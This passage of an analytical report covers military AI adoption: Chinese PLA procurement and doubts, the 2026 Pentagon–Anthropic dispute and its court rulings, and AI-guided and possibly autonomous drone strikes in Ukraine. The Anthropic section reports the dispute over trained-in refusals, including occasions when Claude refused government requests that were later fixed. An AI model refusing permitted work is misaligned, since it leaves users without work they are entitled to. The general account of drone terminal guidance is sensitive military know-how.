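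Two later studies cover notices from January 2023 to December 2024. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined who won the contracts and found 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Of the 338 organisations that won at least twice, almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. But state-owned arms companies and research institutes with defence ties took 11 of the top 15 places, so private firms have joined the old suppliers without displacing them. The South China Morning Post highlighted one newcomer, a drone maker in Chengdu that sold the PLA a full combat system.

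The number of awards rose about 20 percent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16 percent. The rise suggests that the PLA was buying more AI, but units could also have been publishing more of their purchases.

The latest study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 requests to suppliers to show what units ask for. The PLA wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar data, combine pictures from satellites and drones, and work out the orbits of other countries' satellites. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of faked video and audio, built from material in at least ten languages. Several requests were for software to predict unrest from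 the world's news and social media.

Many requests gave the supplier only three to six months to finish, similar to the six months Hegseth gave his project leaders. Many also required bidders to have been in business for three years, which excludes the newest companies. Some specified American chips, or models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that has trained its models on American hardware.

None of this shows how much AI Chinese forces use. Neither of the later studies covers classified documents, and Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapon, so the most important programmes are probably missing. They also could not tell whether a request led to a working product. Reuters' *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* describes a 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but its reporters could not find out whether anyone had supplied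 them. Other researchers will also struggle to check the 2026 study, since the requests are no longer online and it omits references to individual documents because of their sensitivity.

The gap matters for the competition argument, which is about fielding systems early. The PLA's small contracts with short deadlines are what one would expect from an army that is experimenting, whether it will rush the results into service or test them for years.

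### Chinese writers' doubts

Articles by Chinese officers and engineers are less confident than the official plans. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People in the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead. Researchers at Tsinghua University, one of China's best, even wrote that military AI in China was "still in its infancy".

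Many Chinese writers worried about poor data. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA recorded some military data on paper and seldom digitised it. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has no recent combat records for training software. It can use data from exercises, but exercises are smaller and less intense than battles, and a system trained on them may behave differently in a war. Some writers argued that even combat records would be hard to use, because deception and confusion make it difficult to label events correctly.

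They also doubted that commanders would or should trust software whose reasoning they cannot check. An officer might ignore good advice or, through automation bias, accept bad advice. Some writers feared that unreliable systems would kill civilians, hit friendly troops or escalate a crisis. They considered the PLA's standards and testing too weak. Hegseth, by contrast, listed testing among the obstacles to adoption.

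The articles are at least four years old and predate DeepSeek's models. Some of the writers also had something to gain from pessimism. The vice chairman of a sensor industry association, for example, described Chinese sensors as inferior and then asked for state funding to improve them. But criticising the PLA can damage a career in China, so published doubts may understate private ones. Bresnick also found that the writers favoured developing these weapons, even as they questioned whether the technology was ready.

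Official outlets continue to express both views. On New Year's Eve 2024 the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, argued that AI must remain a tool under human judgment, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). A later article, covered by the South China Morning Post, warned that models that tell users what they want to hear would corrupt commanders' decisions. But in April 2026 the newspaper urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, citing the use of AI in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, as Liu (2026) reported.

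China's defence ministry makes similar promises to foreigners. The ministry's spokesman said in Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) that all relevant weapons must be under human control. He was replying to a question about the Pentagon's demands on American AI companies, so China gave up nothing by making the promise and made its rival look reckless. The newspaper articles are somewhat better evidence because they are written for Chinese officers, who may have to act on them.

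### Does party control discourage delegation?

An army can delegate a decision to a junior officer or to a machine, and the Chinese Communist Party has different reasons to worry about each. Junior officers who decide for themselves may prove disloyal or disobedient. SWP's *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* concludes that the party's insistence on unified leadership requires decisions to be extremely centralised in Xi's hands. *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US Army's T2COM, explains that commanders at company level and above share responsibility with a political officer.

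AI can reinforce central control of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a superior sets the aim and lets subordinates choose how to achieve it. Some Chinese officers see benefits in this approach, but according to *The PLA and Mission Command*, Xi prefers new technology to independent thinking, and Chinese forces must increasingly rely on automated decision-making to carry out central orders. Probasco and colleagues similarly think that the PLA wants decision-support systems partly because it does not trust its officers' judgment. Some PLA researchers hope for an AI "command brain", although NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes it as a distant prospect.

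Xi's purges have strengthened that reason. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two members of the Central Military Commission with substantial operational experience. The commission has shrunk from seven members to two, including Xi. Nobody outside the leadership knows why the purges happened. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) lists competing explanations, including corruption, factional politics and Xi's belief that the generals were slowing modernisation.

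Autonomous weapons might appeal to the party because they cannot join a coup, but they also cannot be held responsible for a mistake. PLA Daily stresses the second point. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports that keyword searches of the newspaper found 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 that gave commanders the final decision over AI. Articles mentioning AI also became much more common, so the share of them making this point rose only from about 5 to 6 percent. The newspaper justified commanders' final say in the language of battle and responsibility more than 20 times as often as in the language of party control.

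Lim cautions that the professional language may also protect the standing of the officer corps. Fear of becoming obsolete would lead to the same articles, since officers whose authority rests on their judgment have good reason to insist that no machine can replace it. The official position has not stopped research into greater autonomy. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises an article on PLA-linked work on lethal drone swarms that would attack with minimal human oversight in city fighting, perhaps in Taiwan. Such research may not lead to deployment, but it is a reason for outsiders not to treat the newspaper's position as a limit on what the PLA will build.

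Party control may also spoil the software that the party wants. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate how ready their units are, and Lim argues that these false reports will end up in the data that decision-support systems use. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against fabricated training results, so the leadership evidently knows that officers falsify reports. The problem would affect software that relies on reports from people much more than software that processes sonar or camera images. Lim's prediction is persuasive, but nobody has yet identified a Chinese system that failed for this reason.

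### Rivalry and habit

The PLA's requests for submarine detection and satellite tracking are plainly a response to the United States, as they target two areas of American superiority. The United States is also responding to China. Hicks designed Replicator to offset China's advantage in numbers, and in December 2025 the Pentagon told Congress that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with American ones, according to DefenseScoop (2025). In a Lawfare interview, Bresnick said that Americans worry about China catching up while the Chinese worry that they are still behind.

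Other purchases have older or domestic causes. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, found that China's supposedly autonomous weapons had grown out of its existing strengths in drones and missiles. In *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, traces the first PLA-linked patent application for drone swarms to 2009 and argues that the PLA had settled on swarms and large, sophisticated drones before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

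Small, cheap and mostly simple drones came to dominate in Ukraine, and swarms have been rare. PLA writers nevertheless treat the war as a step towards swarms. In March 2026 state television showed a system called Atlas, which launches 48 drones from one vehicle and can coordinate 96. ISW attributes the PLA's persistence with swarms to inertia and to the purges, which make it dangerous for officers to question an established priority.

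But geography may explain some of it. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, far beyond the range of most of the small attack drones used in Ukraine. A military preparing to cross it needs longer-range drones, and swarms might help to exhaust Taiwan's air defences. ISW mentions this use of swarms and accepts that the Chinese approach may prove better. Its report relies on a selection of Chinese publications, so it cannot establish how widely PLA officers share these views.

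The PLA also buys AI for domestic use, and American restraint would not reduce that demand. Probasco and colleagues found requests for portable deepfake equipment for Tibet and for software to score the risk posed by people's phone use, possibly including that of PLA staff.

Rivalry with the United States seems to determine much of what the PLA wants to defeat, while habit and domestic politics influence what it buys to do so. The evidence cannot show how China has reacted to the American drive of 2026. The procurement data end in December 2024, a year before Hegseth's memorandum. The five-year plan came two months after the memorandum, but such plans take far longer than that to prepare. Establishing whether the two countries are now responding to each other would require later Chinese contracts and, above all, test results, which neither side is likely to publish.

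### Four states with other reasons

Some states would automate their forces even if the United States and China stopped competing. Russia, for example, needs weapons for the war it is fighting. Its long-range drone operations suffered after it lost access to Starlink, an American satellite internet service, in February 2026. That loss gives it a reason to want drones that work without a communications link. Russia also created the Rubikon centre, which fights with drones and passes lessons from the front to drone developers.

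ISW believes that subordinates hide bad news from Russian commanders, as they do from Chinese ones. Yet Russia has repeatedly changed how it combines drones and missiles. This suggests that a political culture of loyalty slows learning less in wartime, because losses are hard to hide from the troops who suffer them.

Israel also faces active threats. It has a small population and relies heavily on reservists, whose employers lose them whenever the army calls them up. These conditions make software that lets fewer analysts examine more targets attractive, and Israel has built such systems, including Lavender and Gospel. Exports are a second motive. Israel's defence ministry reported record arms sales of almost $15 billion for 2024, and a large export business helps a small country pay for research that its own orders could not support.

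The United Kingdom has no enemy on its border and is probably adopting military AI mainly because of its alliances. The government's defence review of June 2025 put NATO first and promised a £1 billion "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027. CSET reports that the Royal Navy has already adopted StormCloud, which links troops, drones and sensors in one network. A British force that could not exchange data with American forces at their speed would be less useful to its most important ally, so American adoption puts pressure on Britain to adopt AI regardless of what China does. Uncrewed systems also appeal because the regular army is small, with roughly 70,000 trained soldiers.

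Turkey began building armed drones after the United States declined to sell it any. Its best-known drone maker, Baykar, has since sold the TB2 to dozens of countries and earns most of its revenue abroad. That gives Baykar a commercial reason to add autonomous functions if foreign buyers ask for them, even if Turkey's own forces do not need them.

These motives are partly inferences from each country's situation, since governments do not publicly rank their reasons. Turkey also has a long conflict with Kurdish militants, and Russia wants to remain an arms exporter. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to restrain autonomous weapons would not stop a state without an AI industry from acquiring them, because it could buy a drone from Turkey or Israel with the software already installed.

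## What disputes between the Pentagon and AI companies show

The United States depends on a few domestic companies for the most capable AI models, much as a state that buys drones from Turkey or Israel depends on a foreign supplier. These companies build the models mostly for civilian customers and sell the Pentagon access. A supplier can slow military adoption by limiting how the armed forces use its model, or speed it up by dropping its limits. In 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic, which had insisted on keeping two limits. The resulting lawsuits made private emails and internal memos public, so this dispute is easier to study than most.

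### From the Maven protest to classified networks

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking their company to leave Project Maven, the drone-video programme. About a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The protest had less effect on the Pentagon, which found other contractors.

Large developers have since relaxed their policies. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, citing the global competition for leadership in AI.

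Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first developer to put frontier models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, mostly from undisputed facts. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules allowed military users to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The rules had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had cleared the company for top-secret work anyway.

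### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause that let the armed forces and their contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Hegseth's January memorandum extended the demand to every supplier. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the memorandum gave the department 180 days to start putting "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services.

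The word "lawful" restricts the Pentagon less than it might seem to, because American law does not ban autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own Directive 3000.09. A supplier that accepts the clause therefore leaves most decisions about such weapons to the Pentagon.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

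Relations worsened after an American operation overseas in January. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave the court press reports identifying it as the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael accused an Anthropic executive of questioning Claude's role in the operation when speaking to a military software supplier. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Lin could not tell from the record what had concerned the executive.

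On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised them, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both a danger to military systems and essential to them.

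Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

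### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. The outcomes depended partly on slight differences in wording between the two statutes' definitions of a supply-chain risk.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
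| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco (Lin) | D.C. Circuit (Katsas and Rao, with Henderson dissenting) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon |

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The government had backed away from its claim that the company had secret access to deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. That left only its statement that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that Hegseth and Trump had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order against contractors, Military Times reported.

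The D.C. Circuit had signalled a different approach in April, when it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so in his view it manipulates Claude, even if with "noble intentions". He cited occasions when Claude had refused requests from government users. Lin's order describes one of them, which involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the national security version, and Anthropic then worked with it to fix the problem.

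In her dissent, quoted by MeriTalk, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that a contractor must now accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. She thought Congress meant the law for dangers such as foreign sabotage. Her concern is reasonable, since most software suppliers build some restrictions into their products. The secretary must still find that a restriction threatens national security, but the majority gave him wide latitude to decide whether it does.

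Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two readings are compatible because the statutes differ. The courts' views of the Pentagon's motives are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while Katsas concluded that they acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term.

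Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

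### Trust in a model that may refuse

A commander who plans an operation around a model must know that the model will carry out lawful orders. Katsas's majority took seriously the possibility that constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail. As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing incoming missiles could not stop to make such a call. Lin, however, described the call as part of an offer to allow exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

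The Pentagon's argument is weaker for the version of Claude it used, because the two limits were contract terms and Anthropic could not see how the military used the model or alter it after delivery. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also tested each new version before approving it. But Anthropic could train refusals into a later version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the D.C. Circuit considered this possibility sufficient.

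Testing might not reveal such refusals. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers called AI models too enormous and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware. That point supports Anthropic's case at least as much as the government's, because testers who cannot tell whether a model will refuse an order can hardly be sure that it will distinguish a tractor from a tank.

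Anthropic's best argument is that current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets on their own, and that their developer knows a good deal about how they fail. The Pentagon can reply that Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing and senior approval, but that reply is less convincing because Hegseth cut the office that oversees such testing.

### Who sets the limits

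The Pentagon also argues on democratic grounds that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. AFPI, a think tank allied with President Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. AFPI accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that a company should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. Replacing a model that many systems already use takes time, so a supplier's conditions can constrain the armed forces even when alternatives exist.

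Anthropic accepted much of the democratic argument. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The argument gives the Pentagon good reason to buy elsewhere, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but does not justify forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

Elected lawmakers could also set the limits. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate draft from June that would write the standard of appropriate human judgment into law. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and would ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House draft leaves more to the Pentagon, and Congress had passed neither by early December.

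### What competitors accepted

Hegseth had other suppliers. Press reports in February said that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and included the principle of human responsibility for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons.

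These limits resemble Anthropic's, but the one on weapons is looser because human responsibility, like the standard in Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that was taking over some of Anthropic's work. Outsiders would need the full contract to judge who was right.

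Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting the company in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed another, as did technology trade groups. Some of these supporters may have objected only to the punishment, not to the Pentagon's terms.

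### Competition or coercion

Competition among suppliers seems to have weakened their restraint between 2018 and 2026. When a company refuses a contract, a rival can step in, and the armed forces may still get what they wanted. Developers are arguably in a weaker position than the two states in the earlier game, because the Pentagon may need only one capable supplier to accept its terms. A single developer could therefore undermine a limit that most would keep as long as the others did.

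Yet competition does not explain why the Pentagon punished Anthropic. A customer with good substitutes can switch, and Hegseth's threat to compel supply suggests he thought Claude would be hard to replace. The military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Government agencies also worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model that is good at finding software flaws. The government put the most pressure on Anthropic through its power over Anthropic's other customers.

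One case is not enough to separate these causes. Altman might have held out for stricter terms if Hegseth had not just punished a competitor, or he might have signed the same agreement. It is also unclear whether the dispute slowed adoption, since nobody has published a comparison of how well the Pentagon's replacements for Claude work. Accounts also differ on which uses Anthropic prohibited. Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, but Lin's order records only two remaining restrictions, and RedState, which is sympathetic to the administration, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed.

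Anthropic claims that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Its stock market listing on 19 November still raised $81.3 billion, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. A company with so many civilian customers can survive a refusal that would probably ruin a smaller company that depends on defence contracts.

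## What recent wars show

The Pentagon and Anthropic argued over whether current AI is reliable enough to choose targets. In Ukraine, both armies use software for parts of an attack because jamming makes their drones miss.

### From a jammed radio link to an onboard lock

The most common strike weapon at the front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with an explosive charge that a pilot steers by video feed. The pilot sends commands over one radio link and receives the picture over another, and a jammer blocks both links with radio noise. Jammers once protected only the most valuable equipment, but The Christian Science Monitor describes them as common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. Hills, buildings and the curve of the earth also block the signal as a drone descends, so a pilot may lose the picture in the last seconds, when she most needs it to steer the drone onto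 its target.

Terminal guidance lets the drone finish those seconds alone. A typical attack has six steps:

1. The pilot flies the drone by radio to the area and searches for something to attack.
2. She finds an armoured vehicle in the video and places a marker on it. This is the lock.
3. The onboard computer stores the appearance of the marked patch and finds it again in each new frame, although it grows and turns as the drone approaches.
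4. When the vehicle drifts to the left of the picture, the software steers left. It makes such corrections many times a second.
5. The drone enters the jamming and the pilot's screen goes blank. The camera and the computer are on the same aircraft, so guidance continues without a radio link.
6. The drone hits the vehicle, or the software loses it behind smoke or trees and the drone misses.

One Ukrainian module, the TFL-1, covers the final 400 to 500 metres of an FPV drone's flight, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that target lock works from one to two kilometres away.

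Because the pilot chose the vehicle, this is a semi-autonomous weapon. A drone that chooses its own target uses software to compare the camera image with categories it has learned, such as trucks or fuel tanks, and locks onto a match. Both kinds of drone can behave identically after the lock, so a witness who watches the dive cannot tell which kind it was. But a tracker may mistakenly switch from the marked vehicle to the one beside it, while a drone that chooses its own target may pick a tractor that no pilot would have marked.

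Jamming also disrupts satellite navigation on the way to the target, so some drones navigate by recognising landmarks, as IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* explains. Navigating this way doesn't involve choosing a target either, but wartime reports often call all these functions "autonomous". CSIS notes that Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, and that its military uses "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned".

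Pilots can also avoid jamming by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unreels behind it. Nobody can jam the cable, but it adds weight and limits range, so pilots have fewer alternatives to onboard guidance at longer distances. A Ukrainian pilot told Reuters that he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without onboard guidance (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025).

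Russia introduced machine vision on its Lancet munition in the second half of 2023, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with similar capabilities in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW). Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates large-scale use of machine vision on Ukraine's FPV drones to 2025 and on its longer-range drones to 2026.

The Hornet, the most widely used of the longer-range drones, may already be an autonomous weapon. A defence source told Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. Trench Art's *The Tech Took Years To Get Here* (2026) describes Hornets that "autonomously hunt" for supply trucks up to 100 miles behind the front. Neither account makes clear whether an operator approves each target. If not, Ukraine is using autonomous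 weapons on a far larger scale than any of the disputed incidents below suggests.

### Hit rates, crews and costs

In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most first-person-view (FPV) drone units hit their target 30 to 50 percent of the time, and that the rate for new pilots might be only 10 percent. He mainly blamed jamming and predicted that drones with AI would hit about 80 percent of the time, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Later estimates give the improvement from AI guidance rather than a hit rate. CSIS estimates that guidance makes strikes three to four times likelier to succeed. Forces News, as cited by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, claims that guidance can make inexperienced operators up to four times more effective.

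These figures aren't fully consistent. Four times a new pilot's 10 percent is 40 percent, well short of 80. An experienced pilot with a 30 percent hit rate cannot improve fourfold, since that would exceed 100 percent. The gain is therefore probably largest for novices, which matters to an army that has to train replacements quickly.

The next table converts the hit rates into costs. It uses an assumed drone price of $500, typical of a simple FPV drone, and adds $100 for a guidance module.

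| Case | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New pilot without guidance | 10% | 10 | $5,000 |
| New pilot with guidance, at four times the rate | 40% | 2.5 | $1,500 |
| Most units without guidance | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | $1,000–$1,700 |
| Guidance at the predicted rate | 80% | 1.25 | $750 |

If an AI module raises a drone's price by a fifth, the cost per hit stays the same if the hit rate also rises by a fifth, for example from 30 to 36 percent, and falls if the hit rate rises further. An army can therefore have reason to buy the module even if it doubts that AI will transform war. This calculation leaves out the cost of the crew and of the drones that scout for targets, and a hit often fails to destroy a vehicle.

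Bondar and Mande of CSIS count three to six people for one FPV drone strike, including the pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the charge and a commander who decides on the attack. Terminal guidance hardly reduces this number, because people must still find the target. Software that searched for targets by itself could let one person launch many drones. Jamming explains why armies want terminal guidance, but a shortage of soldiers better explains why they would want to remove the pilot altogether.

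### Delta

Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone and hundreds of thousands of drones a month, by Bondar and Mande's count. It tracks them with software called Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew to show soldiers what was in front of them in the Donbas, the eastern region where the war had started two years earlier. Its developers then added functions as units asked for them, including live video with AI analysis, secure messaging, and a way to keep friendly drones from colliding or shooting at each other. Delta later gained links to older artillery systems and NATO networks, and it now draws on satellites, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through a chatbot.

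Bondar and Mande think this order explains the success. A unit that needed a better map judged each new function by whether it helped, whereas American programmes began with a grand concept and spent years pushing it towards users. Russia has shelved its twenty-year-old plan for an all-encompassing command system in favour of tools its drone units adopted at the front.

Delta does not fit well with the theories of innovation based on tanks and carriers, because neither ministers nor admirals conceived it. But Ukraine's drone force grew with help from a civilian minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as well as from front-line demand. In 2022 he started a programme that opened the market to Ukrainian drone makers, bought their products and helped form the first strike units, according to Military Times' *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* (2026). He later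 became defence minister, and RazomUA reports that his plan to empty the front line of people caused conflict within the military command. The drone force's growth is closer to Posen's account of change led by civilians.

### Attacks in which a machine may have chosen

The best-documented claim of full autonomy concerns a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Kramer's New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that human operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Ukrainian investigators say that once the drone was near the station, its onboard software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

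Ukrainian officials showed reporters two recovered drones with Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia confirmed the type from photographs. The company does not sell them in Russia, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that buyers can get them through resale markets. The attacking drones had no antennas. Antena 3's Romanian account of the investigation, *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, acknowledges that this proves little, since a drone can follow a preset route without one, but adds that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip.

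A capable onboard computer does not prove that the drone can choose its own targets, because a drone also needs one to navigate by comparing its camera picture with stored images. The strongest evidence that it can is the unencrypted code, which officials say listed the types of object the drone would attack. Independent experts would have to examine the code to confirm this.

It is less clear that software decided to kill these three people. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The deaths may therefore have resulted from bad navigation, and people, not software, sent the drone to a civilian petrol station.

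Most of the evidence on Russia's V2U, another fixed-wing drone, is physical. Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart in 2025 and found a Jetson Orin inside. Tom's Hardware dates the drone's first combat use to February of that year. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* says the V2U navigates by comparing live pictures with stored photographs of the terrain. But the hardware shows only what the drone might be able to do. A Ukrainian source quoted by UNITED24 Media describes its machine vision as a tool for terminal targeting, and Antena 3 reports that some V2U tests involved only the last stage of the attack.

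The main evidence for a Ukrainian attack made public on 10 June 2026 is the account of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer. He said that ten quadcopters cut their radio links near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, searched for targets and attacked without human input. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the drones had orders to destroy everything they encountered and killed two Russian soldiers, and it calls the mission a one-off. Kokhanovskyy is well placed to know what happened, but a developer also benefits from a reputation for advanced weapons. Kyiv has not confirmed the test.

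The oldest and weakest claim of an autonomous attack comes from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones and loitering munitions, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had pursued retreating troops in March 2020. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not show that any Kargu-2 had attacked this way or had killed anyone, and the manufacturer's chief executive later said that an operator must approve the target.

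Bondar and Mande write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", but later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. These statements seem contradictory but are compatible if the first sets a higher standard. They use "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a drone receives only a goal, then plans its route, finds the target and decides how to strike. The drone in Zaporizhzhia had a destination and a list of objects, so it would not meet that standard but would meet the Pentagon's looser definition of an autonomous weapon. Their wording is still confusing at best, because they call the V2U "fully autonomous" directly after denying that anyone has achieved end-to-end autonomy. They also make the bolder claim about Russia while urging the United States to begin experimenting. That claim is best read as meaning that Russia is trying out self-targeting drones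 in combat, not that it has mastered them.

### Ukraine's policy

Officially, Ukraine fields no weapons that select and engage targets without a human, and it has supported UN resolutions on the role of people in the use of force. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Ukraine also prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, that would outlaw the terminal guidance its soldiers use every day. Tom's Hardware more plausibly describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage.

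Officials who appeared with Kokhanovskyy said the government was talking to arms companies about loosening the ban. Fedorov, whom President Zelensky dismissed in July 2026, told the New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He said no civilians had died. Such a test might comply with a ban that covers only people, but fuel depots and military vehicles usually have soldiers nearby.

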